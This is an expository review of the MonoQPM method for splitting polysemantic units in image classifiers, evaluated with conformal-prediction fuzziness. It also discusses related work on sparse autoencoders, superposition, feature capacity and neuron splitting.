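Recalibration can also cancel the gain completely. If every picture had the same four probabilities, and the sets had to include the tern to reach the target, the threshold would rise from 0.925 to 0.996, and the set would be gull and tern before and after the split. Splitting helps when pictures differ in how much false evidence they contain, because one threshold has to work for all of them.

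The split hardly affects THR, which gives the set {gull, tern} both before and after it for any probability cutoff between 0.038 and 0.169. A drop in the size of APS sets is therefore the more direct sign that the split has removed false evidence for unlikely classes, while THR sets shrink only if the split also improves the ranking of more plausible classes.

### Fuzziness

The size of a prediction set depends on the coverage that the user asks for. To avoid having to choose one level, Norrenbrock and colleagues report *fuzziness*. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, define it (under the name "observed fuzziness") with p-values. The p-value of a class is roughly the share of calibration scores that are at least as bad as the score of that class:

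p(x, y) = (number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y) + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

A class that fits the picture badly has a low p-value. The fuzziness of one prediction is the sum of the p-values of all the wrong classes:

Fuzziness(x) = Σ_{y ≠ true class} p(x, y)

If three wrong classes have p-values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, the fuzziness is their sum, 0.36. The sum omits the true class because even a very good predictor should usually give that class a p-value that isn't small, as Vovk and colleagues explain for p-values in general.

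Fuzziness can also be read as the average number of wrong classes in a prediction set, taken over every allowed error rate from 0 to 100%. A prediction set with an allowed error rate of α contains the classes whose p-values are above α, so a wrong class with a p-value of 0.30 is in the set for 30% of all possible error rates. A fuzziness of 2.75 therefore means that the sets contain about 2.75 wrong classes on average. This average gives as much weight to error rates that nobody would accept as to useful ones, which is why the researchers also report set sizes at particular levels of coverage.

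Norrenbrock and colleagues count a split as an improvement if it lowers APS fuzziness without raising the negative log-likelihood, −log p for the true class, which the QPM was trained to minimise. They consider a split excellent if it also lowers THR fuzziness. The second condition guards against gains that could come from rescaling the logits. Dividing every logit by the same number makes all the probabilities either more even or less even, which lowers one kind of fuzziness but raises the other. When the researchers compared their method with this rescaling on the bird dataset, only their method lowered both.

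### How MonoQPM finds the concepts in a unit

Splitting the units of a finished QPM one at a time produces MonoQPM. The procedure changes no weights in the earlier layers.

First, the researchers take the training pictures that belong to one of the unit's classes and that the QPM classifies correctly. They then record how each picture passed through the earlier layers. These layers use ReLUs, components that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each channel j, they calculate the share of positions in the picture where the ReLU is on:

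r_j = average over positions of 1[A_j > 0]

Here A_j is the channel's activation. The idea comes from spline theory, which describes a ReLU network as a patchwork of linear functions, one for each pattern of ReLUs that are on or off. Two pictures with similar on/off patterns therefore go through similar computations. If a unit's gull pictures have one kind of pattern and its sedan pictures another, the unit probably combines two separate detectors.

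The patterns from all the layers together would be too long to cluster, and the last layers mostly reflect the network's final decision. The researchers therefore use only the layers up to a certain depth. They choose it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the patterns in a layer really occupy:

PR = (Σ_i σ_i)² / Σ_i σ_i²

The σ_i measure how much the patterns vary in each independent direction. Three equal values give a ratio of 3, while values of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. The researchers find the layer where the ratio peaks and stop at the layer with the highest ratio before that peak. When they included the last 30% of the network instead, they got more concepts per unit but worse predictions.

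The remaining steps turn the patterns into concepts:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the patterns to the few directions in which they vary most.
2. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then finds the single direction that best separates the unit's classes from one another, compared with the variation within each class. Each picture is now one number.
3. The researchers fit these numbers with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of m bell curves, for different values of m.
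4. They choose the m with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and each bell curve becomes a concept.
5. They assign each of the unit's classes to the concepts in which its pictures fall.

The BIC weighs how well the curves fit against how many there are:

BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of pictures and L is the likelihood of the data under the best mixture. Each curve has a centre, a width and a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, which leaves 3m − 1 free numbers. A unit that serves 20 bird species has about 600 training pictures, so a second curve costs 3 ln 600 ≈ 19 and has to raise ln L by at least 9.6 to be worth adding. Statisticians already treat a BIC difference of 10 as very strong evidence for one model over another. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that when MonoQPM splits a unit, the difference is typically ten times as large, and they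 count this as further evidence of polysemanticity.

In the last step, a class can be assigned to more than one concept. If a unit has n_c concepts, a class is assigned to each concept that accounts for at least 1/(2n_c) of its pictures on average, which is 25% when there are two concepts. For example, one unit in a bird model split into a concept for white seabirds, such as gulls, and another for sparrows. The first concept accounted for 66% of the parakeet auklet pictures and the second for 34%, so the parakeet auklet class was assigned to both.

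### What happens to a new picture

To decide which of a unit's concepts is present in a new picture, the method finds the class with the highest logit in the original QPM among the classes that use the unit. Concepts that include this class keep the unit's activation, and the others get the value that the unit has when there is no evidence for it. Each class then adds up its five units as before, using the most active concept where it belongs to several in the same unit.

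In the gull example, the gull has the highest logit among the four classes, so the bird concept stays on and the car concept turns off. This removes the evidence for the two cars but keeps the evidence for the tern.

This rule never changes the network's top answer, because the top class has the highest logit among the classes of every unit it uses. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and any improvement comes from lower-ranked classes. The negative log-likelihood is a useful check because the rule can also make predictions worse. If the network mistakes a sedan for a gull, the rule removes the shared unit's evidence from the sedan, which is the right answer.

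### A baseline that only looks at the classes

Norrenbrock and colleagues compare the procedure with a simpler baseline that ignores how the network processes individual pictures. The baseline uses the ordinary network from the first stage of training, where each class has a weight for each of the 2,048 units. Classes with similar weights are usually similar kinds of thing. For each unit of the QPM, the baseline groups the unit's classes by these weights. It starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. Each final group becomes a concept, so each class belongs to exactly one concept per unit.

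The researchers must choose the total number of concepts. The "one-split" version averages two concepts per unit and the "two-split" version averages three. Units whose classes differ most get more splits. When the researchers varied the total on a mixed dataset of birds and cars, both kinds of fuzziness were lowest at about two concepts per unit and rose with further splitting. They take this minimum as clear evidence that the units are polysemantic.

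They also list the baseline's weaknesses. It can't assign a class more than one of a unit's concepts, it needs weights from an earlier stage of training, and it can't determine the number of concepts by itself. It also favours good predictions by design, because it keeps the evidence for similar classes together.

### Results with ResNet-50

Norrenbrock and colleagues know the right way to divide a unit only for the last dataset in the table, so for the others they have to use predictions as the test. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

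| Dataset | Version | Concepts per unit | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 (200 birds) | QPM | 1 | 2.75 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| | One-split baseline | 2 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| | Two-split baseline | 3 | 1.98 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| | MonoQPM | 2.58 | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Cars (196 cars) | QPM | 1 | 1.92 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| | One-split baseline | 2 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
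| | Two-split baseline | 3 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| | MonoQPM | 2.38 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | QPM | 1 | 20.46 | 9.73 | 1.35 |
| | One-split baseline | 2 | 17.03 | 10.2 | 1.39 |
| | Two-split baseline | 3 | 17.0 | 11.28 | 1.46 |
| | MonoQPM | 4.93 | 16.45 | 9.33 | 1.36 |
| CUBCars (birds and cars) | QPM | 1 | 3.82 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| | One-split baseline | 2 | 2.71 | 1.15 | 0.54 |
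| | Two-split baseline | 3 | 2.68 | 1.21 | 0.56 |
| | MonoQPM | 2.64 | 2.69 | 1.18 | 0.54 |

MonoQPM lowers APS fuzziness on every dataset, by 28% on the birds and 20% on ImageNet. THR fuzziness falls less, by 13% and 4%. The effect is larger than these averages at some levels of coverage. For example, at 88% coverage on ImageNet, MonoQPM's APS sets are 66% the size of the original QPM's. The split has little effect on how closely the actual coverage matches the target.

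The baseline achieves almost all of the gain in APS fuzziness on the birds and beats MonoQPM on the cars. So grouping similar classes is enough to remove most of the false evidence for unlikely classes, and the on/off patterns of the ReLUs add little. The patterns help more in the other columns. On both the birds and ImageNet, MonoQPM lowers THR fuzziness and leaves the negative log-likelihood almost unchanged. The baseline raises the negative log-likelihood on both and, in three of four cases, THR fuzziness, presumably because it separates some classes that share a concept.

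Before the researchers turned it into a QPM, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an APS fuzziness of 2.05 on the birds and 5.49 on ImageNet, and a THR fuzziness of 0.65 and 2.15. MonoQPM does slightly better than the ordinary network on the birds by APS but worse by THR, and it does much worse on ImageNet by both. Limiting each class to five units out of 50 makes the sets much larger, and splitting the units reverses only part of that increase when there are many classes.

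The researchers also varied the number of units and the number of units per class. MonoQPM lowered APS fuzziness in every configuration on four datasets, and THR fuzziness in 88% to 100% of configurations. The one-split baseline lowered THR fuzziness in only 31% of configurations on the bird dataset and 6% on an aircraft dataset. In every configuration, MonoQPM found more than two concepts per unit on average. It generally found more when each unit was used for more classes, which fits the explanation from training.

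### How exact the number of concepts is

Predictions are much weaker evidence of how many concepts a unit has than of whether splitting it helps. Norrenbrock and colleagues repeated the analysis with three alternatives to the BIC. On the birds, the average number of concepts per unit ranged from 2.47 to 3.37, but APS fuzziness stayed between 1.95 and 1.98. On the mixed dataset, the average ranged from 2.03 to 3.74, and fuzziness again barely changed.

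Replacing the on/off patterns gave a similar result. In one variant, the researchers covered everything in a picture except the area where the unit was active, then used DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels, to describe what remained. This produced 4.18 concepts per unit on the birds instead of 2.58, with an APS fuzziness of 2.02. They suggest that all the successful methods find the same important splits and differ on those that hardly affect the output.

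Some of the splits that MonoQPM counts have no effect. For one unit, the BIC chose three concepts, but two belonged to exactly the same classes, so in practice the unit had only two. The researchers acknowledge that the number of concepts should be read together with the classes assigned to each. It therefore makes sense to treat 2.58 as the number of clusters one procedure found, and the drop in fuzziness as the measure of how much the mixing mattered.

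### Birds and cars in one dataset

The mixed dataset, CUBCars, comes closer to providing a right answer. It combines the 200 bird species with the 196 car models from Stanford Cars. Like Baniecki and Biecek, Norrenbrock and colleagues assume that birds and cars share no concept except colour. Colour is unlikely to define a car model, because the same model comes in many colours. So a unit that is used for both birds and cars almost certainly responds to at least two concepts. QPMs trained on CUBCars learn such units, and most of their units aren't specific to birds or to cars.

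To score a split, the researchers take all pairs of classes that share a concept and calculate the fraction that come from the same source. An unsplit unit with ten birds and ten cars has 190 pairs, of which 90 are two birds or two cars, so it would score 0.47. The table gives the average score for three kinds of network.

| Network | QPM | One-split baseline | Two-split baseline | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
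| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

MonoQPM separated birds from cars completely in all three. LDA used the individual class labels but had no information about which classes were birds and which were cars. This is good evidence that the on/off patterns carry information about what activated a unit. The test is fairly easy, though, because pictures of birds and cars differ in almost every respect. A method that passes it may still draw finer boundaries in the wrong places.

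For those finer boundaries, the researchers compared classes by the attributes people had annotated in the bird pictures. With ResNet-50, the average similarity of two classes that share a concept rose from 0.64 to 0.70 after the split. They also used DINOv3 to compare the areas where the unit was active, and this similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.39. The one-split baseline did equally well on both measures and the two-split baseline did better, which isn't surprising because the baseline groups classes by similarity. The DINOv3 comparison also relies on another network's measure of visual similarity, as SemanticLens does, so it is less independent of outside standards than the test based on predictions.

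### Where splitting worked less well

Results with other networks were mixed. On ResNet-34, the pattern on the birds was similar to that on ResNet-50. APS fuzziness fell from 3.06 to 2.25 and THR fuzziness from 1.50 to 1.34, while the negative log-likelihood rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. On Inception-v3, APS fuzziness fell on both the birds and the cars, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.85 to 0.89 on the birds and from 0.50 to 0.52 on the cars. THR fuzziness also got slightly worse on the cars.

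The weakest result came from Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer.

| Swin-tiny on CUB-2011 | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| One-split baseline | 1.44 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| MonoQPM with full activations | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.87 |
| MonoQPM | 1.38 | 1.36 | 0.87 |

APS fuzziness still fell, but the other two measures got worse. The researchers' own standard is that a split shouldn't harm the negative log-likelihood, so this one doesn't count as a success. They think this probably happened because Swin doesn't use ReLUs, which makes the on/off patterns less meaningful. That can't be the whole explanation, since the version that uses full activations instead of on/off patterns had the same problem, and so did the baseline, which uses neither. The Swin QPM also started with much lower APS fuzziness than the ResNet-50 one, 1.56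 against 2.75. Its units may have had less false evidence to remove, so that the harm from wrongly separating classes outweighed the benefit.

Looking at the pictures doesn't show whether a particular split is right. One bird unit split into a concept for white water birds and another for birds that resemble flycatchers. The pictures are consistent with the unit responding to the eye in every bird or to something specific to each group, but the on/off patterns form two clear clusters. Someone who labelled the unit "eye" would count one meaning, whereas MonoQPM counts two.

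## Whether better predictions show that a unit had several meanings

When MonoQPM splits the units of a bird classifier, the prediction sets get smaller. Norrenbrock and colleagues take this as evidence that the units were polysemantic. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A polysemantic unit gives false evidence to some classes.
2. Separating its concepts removes that evidence.
3. Removing false evidence improves prediction.
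4. So if splitting a unit improves prediction, the unit was polysemantic.

The first three steps describe what happens when someone splits a polysemantic unit. The fourth is an inference in the opposite direction, from better predictions to polysemanticity, and it holds only if splitting a monosemantic unit wouldn't also improve predictions.

Splitting a unit could improve prediction even if the unit is monosemantic. Suppose that a unit responds only to red wing patches, and that it raises the scores of ten species of blackbird and ten species of duck, all with red patches. On a picture of a blackbird, the unit raises the ducks' scores too. This evidence is accurate, since the ducks do have red patches. But the other units already favour a blackbird, so splitting the unit into "red patch on a blackbird" and "red patch on a duck" would improve prediction by removing the ducks from the prediction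 set.

MonoQPM could make this split. The on/off patterns it clusters come from the whole picture, so they reflect the water around a duck as well as the patch on its wing. The method then searches for the direction that best separates the classes. However, it can also classify a unit as having one concept, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show examples from birds and cars where it did. They also got similar results when they clustered descriptions of only the area where the unit was active, so backgrounds probably don't explain most of the gain. But their test with birds and cars contains units that almost certainly mix concepts and no units known to have just one, so it can't show how often the method splits a unit that it should leave whole.

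### Mixtures that a split doesn't correct

The first premise fails for some mixtures. Suppose a unit fires on hooked beaks and cliff ledges, and is assigned to five falcon species, all of which have hooked beaks and often appear on cliffs. Both concepts belong to the same five classes, so the false evidence Δz in Norrenbrock and colleagues' formula is zero for every class. If MonoQPM found both concepts, it would assign all five falcons to each, and no score would change.

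An auditor would want to know that the unit mixes beaks and cliffs, even if someone who cares only about prediction could call the mixture harmless. A classifier that recognises falcons by cliffs has a fault. On a picture of a gull on a cliff, the unit would wrongly raise the scores of all five falcons. Putting beaks and cliffs in separate units wouldn't remove this error, because the classifier would still use cliffs as evidence of falcons. A measure based on splitting therefore can't detect the mixture, although a good label would reveal it.

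The second premise depends on knowing which concept is in the picture. MonoQPM infers this from the original classifier's class scores, so when the classifier is wrong, the split can remove true evidence for the right class. The ResNet-50 version gets about 15% of bird pictures wrong, so this could happen often.

Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest a better rule for future work: classify the new picture by its internal activations. The method already has a bell curve for each concept, so it could use those curves to classify the picture without using the class scores. If prediction still improved, that would be much stronger evidence that the split follows something inside the network.

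The third premise is true of only some predictions. The top answer can't change under the current rule, and the true class rarely moves into or out of the top five. With ResNet-50, top-5 accuracy changed by at most 0.08 percentage points on any of the four main datasets. The size of the prediction sets did improve, but it depends on how the classifier distributes its confidence as well as on how it ranks the classes.

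### Whether a split only makes the classifier more confident

MonoQPM does not change the top class's score, but it turns off concepts that belong only to other classes, so any split, sensible or not, tends to raise the top class's probability.

The earlier gull picture shows the problem. Its scores were 6 for the gull, 4.5 for the tern and 3 for each car, and all four classes shared a unit with an activation of 3. A senseless split could put the gull with the sedan and the tern with the coupe. The table compares this split with the sensible one into birds and cars. The losses in the last two rows are negative log-likelihoods.

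| | No split | Birds and cars | Senseless split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of gull | 0.756 | 0.814 | 0.940 |
| Probability of tern | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.010 |
| Loss if it is a gull | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Loss if it is a tern | 1.78 | 1.71 | 4.56 |

The senseless split looks best if the bird is a gull, but by far the worst if it is a tern. If pictures like this always show one or the other, the senseless split improves the average loss only when fewer than about 7% show a tern, whereas the original classifier gave the tern a probability of 17%. So a senseless split can help a classifier that was much less confident than it should have been, but it will usually hurt one whose probabilities were about right. This is why it matters that MonoQPM left the negative log-likelihood almost unchanged with ResNet-50.

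APS prediction sets are especially easy to shrink by making the classifier more confident. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, divided all of a classifier's scores by one number, called the temperature. A lower temperature makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change the order of the classes. For one ImageNet classifier, lowering it from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from 20 classes to 5, still at 90% coverage. They also proved that a lower temperature raises the APS score of every class, and used this to derive an upper bound on the average set size that falls as the temperature falls. Nobody split a unit in these experiments, so smaller APS sets alone are little evidence of polysemanticity.

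Norrenbrock and colleagues compared MonoQPM with this kind of rescaling, and only MonoQPM lowered both kinds of fuzziness. This is good evidence that the gain isn't just uniform extra confidence. However, the comparison covers only the bird dataset, and temperature affects every picture and class by the same rule, whereas a split lowers some classes and leaves others unchanged.

The THR sets are better evidence here, because the 13% fall in THR fuzziness on the birds is harder to attribute to confidence than the 28% fall in APS fuzziness. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested a score that produces the same sets as THR. When they adjusted the temperature of an ImageNet classifier to 1.227, the average size of these sets fell only from 1.95 classes to 1.92, while APS sets grew from 6.34 to 11.1.

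By the same reasoning, some of the weaker results look like the effect of overconfidence. With Swin-tiny on the birds and Inception-v3 on the cars, APS fuzziness fell while THR fuzziness and the negative log-likelihood rose, which could happen if the classifier had become too confident.

Smaller APS sets may also cover difficult classes less well, which an average would not show. In Dabah and Tirer's test, for the 5% of classes with the worst coverage, the average gap from the 90% target was 16.0 percentage points with the smaller sets and 13.8 with the larger ones. Norrenbrock and colleagues check that coverage stays close to the target on average over the test pictures, but not class by class. A class-by-class check could show whether MonoQPM's smaller sets miss the true class more often for rare or confusing birds.

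### Whether any split would help

The most direct control would be to split each unit at random, keeping the number of concepts and the number of classes in each but shuffling which classes belong to which concept. If MonoQPM's own splits gave better predictions than hundreds of shuffled ones, the particular grouping would matter, not just the splitting. Neither the *MonoQPM* paper nor its appendices report this control. It would take little compute, since it needs no retraining and Norrenbrock and colleagues say that a new assignment of classes can be constructed in less than 0.1 seconds.

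Some of their other comparisons partly fill the gap. They replaced the on/off patterns with descriptions from DINOv3. Two of these variants used information from the whole picture, and the researchers judged that neither could split units reliably. The table gives APS fuzziness with ResNet-50.

| Basis for the split | Birds | Cars | Birds and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.75 | 1.92 | 3.82 |
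| DINOv3, summary of the whole picture | 3.39 | 1.90 | 3.70 |
| DINOv3, all patches weighted by the unit's activation | 3.52 | 1.86 | 2.92 |
| DINOv3, only the area where the unit is active | 2.02 | 1.35 | 2.62 |
| MonoQPM | 1.97 | 1.47 | 2.69 |

On the bird dataset, both whole-picture splits were worse than no split, so splitting doesn't always help. On the other two datasets, these same poor methods lowered APS fuzziness, in one case by almost a quarter. The methods weren't random, so they may have found some real groups, but a split doesn't have to be good to improve APS fuzziness slightly.

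A related method does include a random control. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced each neuron with several smaller ones, each keeping a different part of the original's inputs. They removed other connections to keep the total number of non-zero weights the same, then trained the network further. In one task, the network received 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four and had to determine whether all four inputs in any group were on. A network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two according to the groups raised accuracy to 99.4%, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7%.

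Nearly half of the gain therefore came without any knowledge of the concepts. Kong and colleagues explain this by counting collisions. Two groups can collide in one of the new neurons only if all eight of their inputs land there. If a neuron's inputs are split randomly in two, each input has a one-half chance of landing in a given new neuron, and there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128 of what it was. Most random splits separate most groups from one another.

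On image tasks, Kong and colleagues tried to find the right groups from the network's weights, but these splits did only about as well as random ones. They conclude that their grouping method probably missed the true structure. If they had tested only the splits based on weights, the success of those splits would have looked like evidence that the grouping was right.

The experiment by Kong and colleagues shows why researchers should compare a split that improves prediction with a random split before crediting the improvement to the concepts. It doesn't show that random splits would work as well in MonoQPM. Kong and colleagues retrained the network after splitting it, so each new neuron could adapt to its inputs. MonoQPM changes no weights, so a random group of classes stays random.

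### How many meanings

Even if splitting a unit improves predictions for the right reason, the improvement may not show how many concepts the unit has. On Stanford Cars, MonoQPM finds 2.38 concepts per unit and has an APS fuzziness of 1.47, where lower is better. The variant that uses DINOv3 on the active area finds 5.08 concepts per unit and scores 1.35, but the baseline that groups similar classes scores 1.32 with an average of 3. The ranking changes under THR fuzziness, where MonoQPM and the baseline tie at 0.69 and the DINOv3 variant does worse at 0.72.

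Norrenbrock and colleagues varied how easily a class can belong to several concepts and report that APS generally rewards more splitting. Letting the clustering use more than one direction shrank the prediction sets further, but it greatly increased the number of concepts and raised the negative log-likelihood. On an aircraft dataset, some of the concepts that MonoQPM found belonged to a single class, which makes it hard to say whether the method found a concept or just the class. The number of concepts therefore depends on how large an increase in negative log-likelihood one will accept for smaller prediction sets.

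Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) call this problem *feature splitting*. A small SAE may have one unit for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE has separate units for letters, digits and encoded text. The small SAE's base64 unit then has one meaning if we count by the small SAE's units, but three if we count by the larger one's.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would settle the question. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

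To test completeness, they inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then reconstructed the language model's activations better. If the error fell, the unit had added something new, and if it rose, the unit mostly duplicated what was already there. They found that small SAEs lack some units that larger ones have. For example, an SAE with 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. This is also a test of predictive utility, because it measures how well the SAE predicts the activations.

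Larger SAEs had the opposite fault, because many of their units weren't atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six units and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine units, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training rewards having few active units, so it favours a single "blue square" unit even though the model may represent blue and square separately.

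Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions that a first one had learned. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check this, they gave a language model descriptions of a unit's parts and asked it to pick the unit from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the units.

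They conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of atomic units, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist at all. "Einstein" can therefore count as one meaning for someone tracing facts about physicists and as several for someone tracing how the model builds its representation of him.

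In Zhang and Wang's framework (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026), one can check whether a unit has a single concept only against a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. If an SAE has fewer units than there are concepts in the set, it must leave out some concepts or combine several in one unit. If it has more units than concepts, some units must be unused or duplicate others.

Zhang and Wang also argue that an average over units is a poor summary, because a few units supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, each with thousands of units, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The units with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret, so an SAE could look monosemantic on average while the units that contributed most were not. Fuzziness has an advantage here over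 counting concepts, because a mixture that adds false evidence to many pictures affects fuzziness more than a mixture that rarely matters.

### Where human categories come back in

Norrenbrock and colleagues want a measure that makes no assumptions about which concepts a network has learned. Their main test comes close because nobody has to describe a unit, but it still depends on human categories at the output. People decided which pictures show a western gull, and both the clustering and the fuzziness use those decisions. If the same unit were used in a task that only separated birds from cars, distinguishing gulls from sparrows would not help. Depending on these categories is reasonable because they define what the network was trained to do, but it means that the result describes the unit in that particular task.

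The additional checks rely on human categories more directly. One compares the classes in a concept using 312 attributes that people annotated. If MonoQPM had found concepts that people lack, the classes in those concepts need not share these attributes, so a method could be right and still score badly on this check.

The check by dataset of origin assumes that birds and cars share no concept except colour. But a unit that fires on small, round, shiny things would respond to both a bird's eye and a headlight. MonoQPM would probably separate the two because the pictures differ in many other ways, and this would count as a success even though the unit had one meaning. The third check uses visual similarity, as measured by DINOv3, instead of human descriptions. All three checks can expose a bad split between things that obviously differ, but they can't confirm that the classifier itself treats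 two groups differently.

### Five test units

The two kinds of score should disagree most about units whose labels don't match how they are used. The verdicts in the table come from reasoning about how the scores work, not from experiments. They assume that the label score compares several descriptions, as PRISM does, and that the splitting score counts a second meaning only if a split improves prediction.

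A label score compares only the wording of descriptions, so it should count too many meanings for an unnamed concept and too few for black and brown plumage. The splitting score should be right in both cases, unless it counts other differences between the classes as a second concept, as it might with the red patches of blackbirds and ducks.

| Unit | Verdict of a label score | Verdict of a splitting score |
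|---|---|---|
| One named concept: red wing patches | One meaning, correctly | One meaning, unless the classes that share the patch differ in other ways |
| One unnamed concept: a coherent pattern with no word for it | Several meanings, wrongly | One meaning, with the same risk of a false split |
| Two concepts with similar names: black and brown plumage, for different species | One meaning, wrongly | Two meanings, if the split removes enough false evidence to affect the prediction sets |
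| Two concepts with different names and the same use: hooked beaks and cliff ledges, for the same five falcons | Two meanings, correctly as a description of what activates the unit | One meaning, correctly as a description of its effect on the classes |
| An unrelated mixture: gulls and sedans | Two meanings, correctly | Two meanings, correctly |

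## Other measures that do not depend on names

A splitting score like MonoQPM's tests one kind of prediction, namely which classes remain plausible for a picture. Researchers have proposed several other ways to measure mixing without comparing descriptions, and "utility" means something different in each: a lower training loss, a neuron that still works after losing most of its weights, a shorter explanation, or a tool that helps an investigator find something out. A unit can look mixed by one of these standards but not by another.

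### The cost of sharing a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. If W_i is the vector that the network uses for feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to a length of 1, the *dimensionality* of the feature is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of a feature as

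C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

If you multiply the top and bottom of the first formula by ‖W_i‖², you get the second, so both define the same quantity. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its sum over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

When two features share one dimension, their vectors are just two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and

C₁ = w₁⁴ / (w₁⁴ + w₁²w₂²) = w₁² / (w₁² + w₂²)

With equal weights, each feature gets half a dimension. With weights of 2 and 1, the first gets 0.8 and the second 0.2. The five features spaced around a circle in the earlier example get 0.4 each.

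Scherlis and colleagues connect capacity to prediction through a toy task. The network has to output a weighted sum of squared features, but it has fewer neurons than features. If the features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error that comes from interference is

2 Σ_i n_i² (1/C_i − 1), where n_i = ‖W_i‖²

This is 4 for two features that share a dimension with weights of 1, and it would be 0 if each had its own dimension. Here capacity shows exactly how much the predictions would improve if the features stopped sharing, which a splitting test is meant to estimate from outside.

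In the same model, dropping one of two features that each have an importance of 1 would add k − 1 to the loss, where k is the average fourth power of the feature's value. The value of k is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. With the best choice of weights, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when k is above 3, which is k for a bell curve. So rare features tend to share, as in the earlier account of superposition.

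Capacity does not reflect the sign of the overlap between features or their alignment with the neurons, both of which matter for a unit's meaning. Because the formula squares the overlaps, weights of 1 and −1 give the same capacities as weights of 1 and 1. But when only one feature is present, a network that can treat positive and negative values differently can distinguish the two features with the first pair of weights and not with the second. Capacity also stays the same if you rotate all the feature vectors together. Two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons, each have a capacity of 1 even though both neurons respond to both features. Capacity therefore measures superposition but misses polysemanticity that comes only from misalignment with the neurons.

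The larger obstacle is that computing the sum over j requires knowing all the features. The researchers knew them in these experiments because they had created the data. In a real network, one could use the directions from an SAE instead, but the result would then depend on the SAE. If the SAE had learned two nearly identical directions for one feature, each would get a capacity of about half, as if two different features were sharing the same space.

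Elhage and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property that reliably gets its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This definition allows for features that people can't name. Their example is a chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might have discovered but people don't yet understand. Applying the definition would require training larger networks, though, and it isn't clear that these would converge on one list of features. Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs do not.

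### Accuracy after separation

Kong and colleagues split neurons without adding non-zero weights, and also measured capacity before and after the split. The table shows total capacity in their task with on/off inputs in groups of four, starting from a network with eight neurons.

| Number of groups | Unsplit network | Split by group | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

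With 32 groups, the unsplit network's capacity was already close to its maximum of 8, so a rise to 16.9 was possible only because the split network had more neurons. With eight groups, random splits raised capacity almost as much as informed ones, but informed splits consistently gave better accuracy. Capacity shows that features overlap less after a split but may not show whether the right inputs ended up together.

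In these experiments, accuracy rose most in the networks with the fewest neurons. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a random split raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% in a network with three neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% in one with ten. The smaller gain would be expected if fewer features had to share each neuron in the larger network. Extra neurons alone don't explain the gains, since networks with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights generally did worse when the new neurons had overlapping inputs.

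Better accuracy after splitting a whole layer is evidence that sharing was limiting the network's performance. It doesn't identify which neurons were polysemantic, and these networks were far smaller than the ones people want to interpret.

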